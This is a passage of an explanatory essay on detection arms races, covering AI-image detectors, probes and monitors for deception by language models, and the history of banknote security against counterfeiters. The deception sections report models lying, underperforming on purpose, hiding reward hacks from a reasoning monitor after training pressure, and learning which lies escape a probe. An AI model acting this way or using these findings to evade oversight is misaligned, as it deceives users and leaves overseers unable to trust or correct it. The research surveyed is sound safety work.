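| Fleet, 10 examples | 88.2% | 3.0% |

PLM was the best of the fixed detectors in the comparison. Fleet had no advantage over it with a single example but caught many more fakes with ten, though its false positive rate was then about 15 times PLM's. On a platform where 1% of images are fake, about 79% of the images PLM flagged would be fake, compared with 23% of those Fleet flagged. Fleet ranked the images better overall, so a stricter threshold might give it a better balance of errors.

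A detector in real use would need repeated updates. In a smaller test with five generators in sequence, each update raised Fleet's accuracy on the newest generator by between 4 and 22 percentage points, and Fleet maintained its accuracy on the earlier ones.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LiteUpdate*, use 500 images and choose them more carefully. They look for images that were hard for the old detector to classify, mostly ones it got narrowly wrong, and have the new generator make pictures from the same prompts. To limit forgetting, they then average the internal settings of three versions of the detector, weighting the old version at 60% and two updated versions at 20% each. This raised one detector's average accuracy on images from Midjourney from 87.6% to 93.0%.

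All of these methods require images that developers know came from the new generator. These are easy to get when a company sells access to its generator, but much harder when a criminal group has modified an open model and keeps it private.

### Paying people for new fakes

BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, tries to solve the collection problem with an ongoing competition. Some participants earn rewards for supplying new synthetic media and others for submitting detectors that recognise it. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that output from new generators enters the competition within hours. BitMind builds its product from the winning detectors and the data.

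Two BitMind employees compared versions of a detector from different dates on generators missing from the oldest version's training data. The AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. BitMind profits if customers believe that ordinary detectors become outdated. The comparison suggests that fresh data helps, but it doesn't show that the newer versions can anticipate generators, because their training data may have included the ones in the test.

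Miyachi and Uys also report weaker results on a collection of deepfake videos that circulated online in 2024. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.822, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 24% of the fakes.

New fakes may enter the competition within hours, but BitMind's customers don't necessarily get an updated detector that quickly. The version evaluated in the paper dates from April 15, 2026, and BitMind's service was still using it when the paper came out in July, about three months later.

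### What a delay costs

A simple calculation shows how much such delays matter. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes from the generators it has trained on and 40% from newer ones, which is about what RINE and B-Free managed on the late-2025 images from X. If new generators make 30% of all fakes, the detector catches:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 40% = 78.5%

The detector misses 21.5% of all fakes, and more than four-fifths of those come from the new generators. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the new generators' share of fakes lowers the overall detection rate by 5.5 points.

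The share depends on how long ago the developers last updated the detector and how quickly people switch generators. Suppose each update covers every generator released so far, and that generators released since then gain either 5 or 10 percentage points of all fakes each month:

| Months since the last update | New generators' share (5 points a month) | Fakes caught | New generators' share (10 points a month) | Fakes caught |
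|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 92.3% | 10% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 89.5% | 20% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 86.8% | 30% | 78.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 78.5% | 60% | 62.0% |

If people switch generators twice as fast, detector developers have to update twice as often to keep the same results. In practice, people switch at an uneven rate. Chrysidis and colleagues found that surges in notes about AI images and videos often coincided with the release of a major generator, or with a company making one free to use. A detector's accuracy can therefore drop a lot within weeks of a popular release.

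Developers can also slow the decline by making detectors that work better on unseen generators. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, PLM caught roughly 76% of fakes from new generators. If the detector in the example did the same, instead of catching 40%, it would catch 89.3% of all fakes six months after an update, at the slower rate of switching. The original detector would need an update every two months to do about as well. Better detection of new generators also complements more frequent updates, because the catch rate falls less while developers prepare the next one.

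These averages cover everyone who makes fakes, including people who never think about detectors. Someone trying to evade a particular detector can choose a generator it wasn't trained on, and then faces the 40% rate however rare that generator is. Updating the detector raises the risk of being caught only until that person switches again. The detector's developers also can't choose when updates are needed, because other companies decide when to release new generators.

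## Detecting deception by AI models

A company that checks its own chatbot for lies can look inside the model, but the same sentence can be a lie or an honest answer, a problem that doesn't arise with photographs. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 190 replies in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote exactly "I do not know the answer." The reply was a lie in 78 cases, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and true in the other 112. A model playing an ignorant character could write the same sentence, and people disagree about whether that would be a lie.

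### What the detectors observe

The cheapest deception detectors are linear probes. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer represents it as a list of thousands of numbers, the activations. A probe gives each number a fixed weight and adds up the results. Al Zami and colleagues get their weights by having the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracting one average from the other:

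d = average activations in deceptive role-play − average activations in honest role-play

score = (z · d) ÷ |d|

Here z is the list of activations for the response being tested, averaged over its tokens. The dot means multiplying each number in z by the matching number in d and adding the products, and |d| is the length of d.

Suppose a model had only three activations, which averaged (4, 1, 2) in deceptive responses and (2, 2, 2) in honest ones. Then d is (2, −1, 0). Without the division by |d|, which rescales every score equally, a new response with activations (5, 1, 7) scores 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 7 = 9. The average deceptive response scores 7 and the average honest one 2. With a threshold halfway between them, at 4.5, the probe flags the new response. The third activation is unusually high but doesn't affect the score, because its average was the same in both groups.

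Many other probes use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best separate a set of training examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known method for creating those examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it pairs a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", with two instructions. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The statement is the same both times, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction. The method also leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

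Another approach is to question the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) asked unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier worked across several models. *Telling FIBS* combines questioning with a probe. The researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in the model's reply once with "Yes." and once with "No.", and compare the probe's scores for the two versions. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

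A detector can also be a second language model that reads the conversation, sometimes including the reasoning the first model wrote before answering. If that reasoning contains a plan to mislead the user, the second model only has to detect it. This method doesn't require access to the first model's activations, but running a powerful model on every conversation is expensive, and written reasoning doesn't always match the computation that produced the answer.

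### Results on different kinds of lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on scenarios that included hiding an insider trade and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. The probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 and detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

When Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 across ten datasets and averaged 0.689. On deliberate underperformance it was 0.518. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained evidence of deception, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often failed to detect another.

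They then trained 2,000 probes to find out what made the difference. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in results, while the choice of facts and the choice of layer each explained less than 3%. The wording that worked best overall raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this overstates the method's performance because they used the test results to choose the wording. In a fairer check, the probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Someone who knows which kind of lie to look for can therefore expect some improvement.

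Some failures suggest that probes learn something other than honesty. Natarajan's group gave Gemma the role of a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, and it also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such reversals. If a model always answers truthfully in the training examples, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, and a probe could learn to recognise either. In the paper's experiments, when the task called for a lie, probes trained only on truthful contexts had AUROCs near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and lying contexts reached 1.000. The low-scoring probes had learned to recognise the answer the task called for, so their scores did not show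 that the model had hidden the truth.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. Probes trained on instruction pairs did little better than chance on most of its seven datasets, at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. The hardest dataset consists mainly of responses in which a model falsely claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question. The benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on Llama's answers. A similar probe on the model's middle layer ranked the answers well but detected none of the lies at the 1% threshold.

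Ranking these answers well may not be difficult, because most of the lies in that dataset are denials of knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 just by checking whether each reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations. They therefore built another probe from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's replies to both sets, so that the wording couldn't explain any difference between the sets' average activations.

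This probe separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. It may partly have learned to recognise types of question, since a program given only the questions could sort them into the two groups with 95% accuracy. With a second set of more closely matched questions, that accuracy fell to 86%, and the probe built from this set still met all the criteria the researchers had chosen in advance.

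High AUROCs can again hide a low detection rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Gemini agents using software tools under pressure. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for false statements but missed four-fifths of the deceptive records at the strictest threshold:

| Test | AUROC | False positive rate | Deception caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, several scenarios | 0.96 to 0.999 | 1% | 95% to 99% |
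| Al Zami and colleagues, best result on Liars' Bench | varies by model | 1% | 47% |
| *AgentDecept*, false statements | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, false statements | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| *Telling FIBS*, denials of a hidden goal | 0.995 | 3% | 94% |

Even a false positive rate of 1% may be too high for a chatbot that rarely lies. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie and a detector catches 95% of lies but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, only about 9% of the answers it flags will be lies. *AgentDecept* counts false positives per turn, so an honest agent that takes 20 turns has up to about an 18% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

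### More data and larger models

*Telling FIBS* addresses the problem of narrow training data with 163,016 examples of 28 types. Many add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. A model might give an honest answer and then falsely deny that it was accurate, or lie and then admit it. Including both cases keeps the probe from treating every "No" as a lie. The most complex probe in the study is a small neural network that compares activations across tokens and across six layers.

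The researchers tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which some agents also have secret instructions to complete a second, harmful task. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987. The strongest language model monitoring the agents' actions reached 0.977 and cost orders of magnitude more to run.

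The comparison favoured the probes in one respect, because the monitoring models didn't receive the agent's reasoning or its system prompt, where developers put instructions the user doesn't see. An agent's activations can carry traces of both. Detection might be harder if an agent misbehaved without being told to, since there would be no secret instruction for a probe to pick up.

Larger models may be easier to probe for deception, though Trokhymovych's group found the opposite pattern for detectors of machine-written posts. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could distinguish deceptive from honest arguments about factual questions. The probes were no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. *Telling FIBS* also reports better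 detection in larger models. This may be because more capable models internally represent what is true more clearly.

However, Boxo and colleagues also found that many separate directions in the activations encoded deception. They repeatedly removed the direction a probe had used and trained another probe on what remained. They found about 20 directions this way in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A probe that relies on one direction can miss a lie that appears mainly in others.

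### The dispute over labels

All these error rates depend on correctly labelled answers. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. Chughtai had also worked on the Goldowsky-Dill probe.

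A detector that works on reflexive deception may not work on strategic deception, and the two can be hard to tell apart. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent might conclude. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the training may have produced only a reflex. To find out, researchers would have to change what the user knows and see whether the model changes its behaviour accordingly.

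Role-play causes similar confusion. MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a thriller-style scene, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", and assured the president that everything was secure. Under MASK's rules, this reply is dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher. Gemini may therefore have been acting for a reader it expected to recognise the fiction, which is not usually lying.

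A prompt can also change what the model represents as true. Smith's group told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini then says its name is Qwen, it contradicts what it says in other conversations, but may not contradict anything it represents as true in this one.

Another of their examples comes from an early version of a dataset in Liars' Bench. Gemma received a prompt containing a question about viruses, a warning that a correct answer would help the user make a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

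Many researchers respond by setting intent aside and trying to detect known falsehoods. *Telling FIBS* trains its probes mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as a search result, so anyone who reads the conversation can check the label. An audit using Claude Fable 5 estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. That is good evidence that the labels follow the definition, but it can't show that every labelled falsehood contradicts something the model represents as true.

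Smith's group accepts that known falsehoods are easier to study but thinks the problems of role-play and changed beliefs remain. How much these problems matter depends on the detector's purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues are right that a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model is role-playing. But a developer checking whether a model is concealing a plan needs to know more than whether a sentence is false.

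Another response is to train a model to hold a particular belief or goal and then deny it. According to Al Zami and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues (2026) found that existing models of this kind often didn't hold the belief they were trained to deny. Cooney's group built new models and checked their beliefs. Detectors based on activations did much worse on these models, while a second model reading their written reasoning still did well. *Telling FIBS* later reported that its own probes were highly effective in the same setting, so the earlier probes or their training data may have caused the failure. Smith's group would still ask how the researchers verified the beliefs, since the methods for checking them are also used on ordinary models and have the same weaknesses here.

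Written reasoning can supply clearer labels, because a model sometimes states that it intends to deceive. But if researchers label only those cases as deceptive, every lie without a stated intention is labelled honest. A detector could then score well by recognising stated intentions. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents in realistic tasks, whose actions can contradict what they say. They think the problem could be solved and that a good deception detector might already exist, but that its makers would have trouble proving it works.

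### Using a detector in training

Developers could also use a detector to train a model not to lie by penalising it whenever the detector flags an answer. But the model may learn to evade the detector instead, as a GAN's generator does with its discriminator.

Google gave an example of this risk in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to safety for a new model. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. Terms related to these shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety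 & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

A monitor that read only the reasoning and caught every hack mentioned there would have caught 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 11 to 46.

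In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, show that training with a detector can also have the opposite result. Their dataset pairs each of about 65,000 questions with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant about rumours of a problem. The assistant's instructions include a record that the app had recommended unsuitable material to children. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

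The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to check the rest. They gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, to imitate reviewers who prefer a reassuring lie unless warned. They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with either GRPO, in which the model wrote several answers to each question and learned from their estimated rewards, or DPO, in which it learned from fixed pairs of answers.

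With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended heavily on the probe. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the probe caught 95% of the lies in the dataset, and in 93% when the probe caught 57%. DPO was less sensitive to the probe. A model trained with DPO lied in 15% of its answers when the probe caught 82% of the lies.

If a probe catches a share p of lies, the average reward for lying is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. This exceeds the reward for telling the truth only when p is below one-third. Since the model trained under GRPO with the 57% probe still lied at a high rate, it must have learned which lies would escape detection. Almost all its answers did score below the probe's threshold. Many still scored well above ordinary truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have produced more false positives.

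Developers can also discourage evasion by penalising the model for moving too far from a trusted earlier version. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying to nearly zero, while a weak one left it at around 90%. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies and keeping a separate one out of training to check for evasion. They cite related work in which Papadatos and Freedman used a probe to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users.

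Cundy and Gleave's probe read the activations of the original model as it processed the new model's answers, so the new model could fool it only by changing its words. A probe on the new model's own activations, which they did not test, might be harder to fool, or training might change those activations too. Their experiments also used only one dataset and small models. Larger models tend to be easier to probe, but they might also need fewer examples to learn how to evade a detector.

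### The statistical limit with access to activations

If a lie and an honest denial use the same words in the same context, the total variation distance between the texts is zero, so anyone who reads only the text has to guess. The distance between the model's activations in the two cases can still be large.

*Telling FIBS* tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so only its denial was a lie. With the reasoning removed and the transcripts structurally identical, a probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 3%. The gap between those rates means the total variation distance between the activations was at least about 0.91.

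Two separately trained models could differ in ways unrelated to lying, but such differences are unlikely to fully explain the result. In another test, probes distinguished transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from transcripts about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

Activations provide limited extra evidence, however, because the model's weights and the text it has read and written determine them. If a lie contradicts a fact in the conversation, a good enough reader of the whole conversation could detect the lie without the activations. A probe may do so with less computation, but it has no additional information about whether the statement is false. Activations matter more when the truth depends on something the model learned in training, such as a hidden goal or the answer to a question.

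A detector with access to more information can perform worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises earlier work in which access to a model's internals helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already contained enough evidence for a judgement. It also describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, where tools that only questioned the models beat tools that examined their internals.

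*AgentDecept* ran the records of Gemini's behaviour through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's own. GLM's activations can't contain anything about Gemini that wasn't in the records, so the limit for text still applies. Anyone outside the company that owns a closed model faces the same limit.

Training on human text doesn't directly reward a model for having the same activations when it lies as when it is honest, so the argument that better generators must become undetectable doesn't apply to activations. A developer could add that reward by training the model against a probe, but could also choose not to.

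Lies may also have no single feature in common. Smith and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies might be deceptive, but knowing how the table stores those wouldn't help anyone find the other deceptive ones. Real language models don't work this way, but if their lies come from different internal processes, each kind could be easy to detect with the right examples while no single probe catches them all. The results from Natarajan's group fit this explanation better than a lack of evidence, since their probes were nearly perfect on the kinds of lies they were trained on and unreliable on the others.

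## How banknotes are protected and how counterfeiters respond

A central bank, unlike the makers of AI-image detectors, can choose the features that identify its genuine notes and change them when counterfeiters learn to copy them. Over two centuries counterfeiters have moved from engraving to photography, offset printing, copiers and inkjet printers, and each new technology made some feature of a banknote much cheaper to reproduce. Central banks responded with features that the new equipment couldn't reproduce, though several of these responses failed or worked only for a while.

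### Engravers and the Bank of England

In February 1797, people frightened of a French invasion withdrew so much gold from the Bank of England that the government ordered the Bank to stop exchanging notes for gold. To relieve the shortage of coins, the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. Adam (2023), in *Inimitable notes*, explains that until then the smallest note had been £5, worth more than £500 today, so the average person didn't know what a genuine note looked like. The Bank also issued more than 700,000 notes in the month after the crisis, often from worn, re-engraved plates. Genuine notes varied in quality, so a slightly odd one wasn't necessarily a forgery.

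Most forgers were engravers, who could cut a copy of the Bank's plate. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit and imitation notes* also shows a £2 note that a French prisoner of war drew by hand. Even experts struggled to identify some forgeries. Crosby's *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery* quotes the Bank's own engraver, Garnett Terry, who told a court that he "could not have sworn to the forgery" of some £2 notes but for a single mark, which changed every month on genuine notes. A shopkeeper who didn't know about the mark couldn't use it to check a note.

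The Bank relied mainly on punishment. Passing a forged note was a capital crime, and the London Record Society's *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (2007) puts the number of people the Bank prosecuted for forged-note offences at more than 2,000. In 1817 alone it brought 142 prosecutions, which led to 95 convictions and 32 executions. (The Bank's own pages disagree about whether the courts sentenced more than 300 people to death in this period or actually hanged that many.)

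Public anger at the hangings grew, and from 1817 several committees looked for a note that nobody could copy. The Bank had its engravers try to forge each design that craftsmen submitted, reasoning that criminals could copy whatever the engravers could. The last remaining firm, Applegath & Cowper, printed in several colours with very complicated geometric patterns. The engravers still made almost indistinguishable copies, and the patterns made the notes hard to read. According to Adam, the Bank then kept its old design and changed the paper, adopting a watermark of waved lines by the papermaker William Brewer that was too complex and costly for most counterfeiters to reproduce.

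The watermark's effect is hard to judge because in 1821 the Bank went back to paying in gold and the small notes disappeared. An article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, counted fewer than 100 convictions for offences involving Bank of England notes in the next nine years. The return to gold nearly ended forgery, although Crosby attributes the decision to inflation and the national debt. The Bank had found no way to make a £1 note that ordinary people could check.

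### Photography and green ink

According to the Bank of Canada Museum's *It's all there in green and white*, a counterfeiter in the early 19th century needed a skilled engraver with few scruples. By the 1850s, a counterfeiter could copy notes with a camera instead. But early photographs recorded every colour as black, so printers added coloured tints to their notes. In a photograph, the tints came out black and merged with the rest of the design.

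Within a few years, counterfeiters got around this by washing the coloured ink off a genuine note, photographing the black that remained, and printing imitation colours over the copies. Printers then needed a coloured ink that wouldn't come off unless the black came off with it.

Thomas Sterry Hunt, a chemist at Laval University in Quebec, made a green banknote ink in 1857 by heating a chromium compound with very little oxygen and mixing the product with linseed oil. Scientific American's *Important Improvement in Bank Note Printing* called the printed impression "unalterable". An association of American banks formed to suppress counterfeiting asked several chemists to test this claim. One certified that nothing could destroy the ink without destroying the paper. Another removed it by boiling a note in concentrated sulphuric acid, and a third, Charles T. Carney, removed the green and left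 the rest of the note untouched. The association's executive committee then voted unanimously not to recommend the ink. It had reason to be strict, since a counterfeiter who removed the green from a single note could photograph that note and print thousands of copies.

Banknote printers used the ink anyway, including on the US government's Civil War notes, called "greenbacks" for their green backs. It is less clear whether the backs were green for security. The Bank of Canada Museum describes them as the most notable use of Hunt's ink, but *Ink Used to Print Currency*, from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US notes, says there is no definite explanation for the color. The bureau presumes that the protective ink was on the front, and suggests that printers chose an ordinary dark green for the back to hide any tint that soaked through.

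### Operation Bernhard

In early 1940, on Hitler's orders, German intelligence began planning to forge British notes and drop them from aircraft, hoping to wreck confidence in the currency. The air drop never took place, but from December 1942 workers including prisoners and convicted forgers made the notes at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. The operation, known as Bernhard, had its own watermarked paper and everything else it needed. According to The National Archives, which holds the British police and intelligence files, a Bank of England expert found a couple of imperfections in the forgeries but thought that even a specialist comparing one with a genuine note would scarcely notice the difference.

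The forgers never worked out the Bank's numbering system, so they reused the serial numbers of genuine notes. The Bank kept ledgers recording the number of every note it withdrew from circulation. In 1943, according to the Bank of England's museum, a clerk checking a note that had come through a British bank in Morocco saw that the Bank had already "paid" a note with that number, so one of the two had to be a forgery.

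The Bank could use its ledger to expose a physically perfect copy, because the check relied on the Bank's own records and not on how the note looked. But only the Bank could consult the ledger, and it could not detect a copy this way until the genuine note with the same number had come back.

The forgers made 8,965,085 notes with a face value of £134.6 million. Scotland Yard estimated that only 671,622, about 7%, went into circulation. Even so, Britain's security service, MI5, reported in 1945 that nobody in neutral Europe would accept a Bank of England note "except at a very large discount". People couldn't tell which notes were forged, so they discounted all of them.

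Britain withdrew every note above £5. The Bank's museum says this was the response to Bernhard, but Treasury files cited by The National Archives suggest that the difficulty of policing exchange controls mattered more. The forgeries certainly did lead the Bank to rush out a new £5 note with a metallic strip in the paper once it knew the scale of the problem. The £10 note didn't return until 1964.

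### Offset printing and Canada's coloured notes

Governments print the main design of many notes by intaglio. The press forces paper into ink-filled engraved grooves, which leaves raised lines that a fingertip can feel. Offset lithography is cheaper, but its ink lies flat on the paper. Printers make offset plates photographically, which allowed criminals to produce large quantities of notes without an engraver. These notes can fool the public, but trained cash handlers generally detect them easily, according to the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006).

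More colours make the offset printer's job harder, because each ink normally needs its own plate and the plates have to line up. Canada replaced its notes with a multicoloured series between 1970 and 1976. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, collected figures on what happened to passed counterfeits, the fakes that entered circulation before anyone found them, as a share of genuine notes:

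| Note | Coloured version introduced | Peak year for passed counterfeits | Fall in the passed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | June 1970 | 1970 | 99% |
| $10 | November 1971 | 1971 | 99% |
| $5 | December 1972 | 1973 | 99% |
| $50 | May 1975 | 1975 | 98% |
| $100 | May 1976 | 1976 | 93% |

The dates are better evidence than the percentages, because any fall looks large when measured from a peak. Counterfeits of each note peaked at about the time its own coloured version came out, and these releases were spread over six years. A general cause, such as a big police operation, would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Counterfeiters may have made some of the later peaks higher by switching to notes that were still easy to copy.

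Quercioli and Smith think colour worked because people notice it without trying. They also describe the effect as temporary, and by 2004 Canada had a serious counterfeiting problem again.

### Copiers, scanners and inkjet printers

The US authorities had warning of the next change. In 1985 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that colour copiers and scanners could create an "intractable enforcement problem". In 1993 another of its committees identified the combination of scanner, computer and printer as the most important threat. By the time the council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reviewed these warnings, most of what they predicted had happened.

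Quercioli and Smith used Secret Service data to find the share of passed counterfeits that people had made digitally:

| Note | 1995 | 1998 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25.0% | 85.1% | 98.1% |
| $10 | 4.1% | 85.4% | 97.8% |
| $20 | 13.9% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| $50 | 30.5% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| $100 | 12.1% | 53.1% | 55.2% |

These figures leave out counterfeits from Colombia, then a major source of fake dollars. The digital share was smaller when foreign printing was included. Of the $56.2 million in counterfeits passed in the United States in fiscal year 2005, $31.3 million came from inkjet printers and copiers and $21.2 million from offset presses abroad. Digital printing had taken over low-end counterfeiting, but professionals with presses still supplied many of the $100 notes.

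The new counterfeiters were also a different kind of criminal. The National Research Council describes the typical "opportunist" as a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who prints a few $20 notes at home as needed and passes them in person or through friends. These counterfeiters had no stock for police to confiscate, as they could when they raided a printing works. From 1970 to 1985 the authorities seized about 90% of counterfeit US money before it circulated, but from 2000 to 2007 they seized only about 20%.

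The United States began redesigning its notes in 1990 and issued a new $100 note in 1996, the first major change in almost 70 years. The new features included watermarks, security strips inside the paper and ink that changes colour when the note is tilted. A scanner can't record any of these properly. From 2003 the notes also had subtle background colours.

Adding colours to the notes may have been a mistake. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing had interviewed 1,423 people, including cashiers and bank tellers, about how they recognised counterfeits of the 1996 series, and found that they checked colour first. By then any home computer could reproduce it. The National Research Council warned that the coloured notes might be less secure, because cash handlers who saw the right colour might look no further. The habit of judging a note by its colour had been an advantage in Canada in the 1970s,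 but thirty years later it helped counterfeiters.

The council's committee expected the trend to continue. It concluded that digital printing could let counterfeiters "win the battle of the printed image" and that amateurs would be able to duplicate almost any two-dimensional image within a decade, according to *What's in Your Wallet*, an article on the committee's report. Amateurs with that ability would be close to the perfect generator in the impossibility proofs. Real banknotes can still be distinguished from such copies because they have physical properties that no flat image has.

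### Watermarks, colour-shifting ink and clear windows

The papermaker forms a watermark while the paper is wet. Pulp drains through a wire mesh with a raised and sunken pattern, and fewer fibres settle on the raised parts. The finished paper is thinner there and lets more light through, so the pattern appears when someone holds the note up to a window. A scanner records little of the pattern because it lights the note from the same side as its sensor. A counterfeiter can print a faint picture in the right place, but the picture will also be visible when the note lies on a table.

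Counterfeiters can also start from genuine paper by altering a low-value note to look like a higher one, which leaves a real watermark from the wrong denomination. US notes repeat the portrait in the watermark and put the security strip in a different position on each denomination, so anyone who checks can catch this.

Colour-shifting ink contains tiny flakes, each with a transparent layer between two reflecting ones. Some light bounces off the top of the flake. The rest passes through the transparent layer, bounces off the bottom and comes back out, having travelled further by:

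extra distance = 2 × n × d × cos θ

Here d is the thickness of the layer, n is its refractive index (how much it slows light), and θ is the angle of the light inside the layer, measured from straight down. The two reflections strengthen each other when a whole number of wavelengths fits into the extra distance.

Suppose n is 1.4 and d is 430 nanometres. For someone looking straight at the note, the extra distance is about 1,200 nanometres, or two wavelengths of orange light at 600 nanometres. If they tilt the note by about 45 degrees, θ becomes roughly 30 degrees and the extra distance shrinks to about 1,040 nanometres. That is two wavelengths of green light at 520 nanometres, so the ink turns from copper to green. Ordinary printer ink absorbs the same colours at every angle, and a scan records the note from only one angle. Counterfeiters have tried to imitate the effect with craft supplies,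 nail polish and car touch-up paint.

Polymer notes start as a clear plastic film. The manufacturer covers most of it with white ink, leaving a transparent window, and prints the design on top. An inkjet printer can't make paper transparent, so to copy the window, a counterfeiter has to print on plastic, which many inks don't stick to well, or cut a hole in the paper and glue plastic into it. Both are possible, but they take more work per note, and people can see and feel a bad join.

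### Who checks which feature

No single feature suits everyone who handles a note. A shopper has a second or two and no equipment, while a bank's counting machine can measure things that nobody can see. Central banks therefore put several layers of features on each note:

| Who checks | What they check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers and cashiers | Feel of the paper and raised ink, watermark, security strip, colour-shifting ink | Many people barely look |
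| Vending machines and bank counters | Magnetic ink, infrared pattern, ultraviolet fluorescence | Cheap machines may test only one feature |
| The central bank | Features it keeps secret, detailed measurements, its own records | It sees the note only after someone has accepted it |

The layers overlap only partly. In most machines, the sensors read a narrow band of the note as it moves past, so they can easily miss a small strip or patch of special ink. A high-speed counter has about 0.04 seconds for each note. The best commercial readers take ten or more measurements of each note, but the National Research Council lists watermarks, microprinting and portraits among the features that commercial machines don't use. A fake with an excellent portrait but no magnetic ink might get past a cashier and be caught at the bank that evening.

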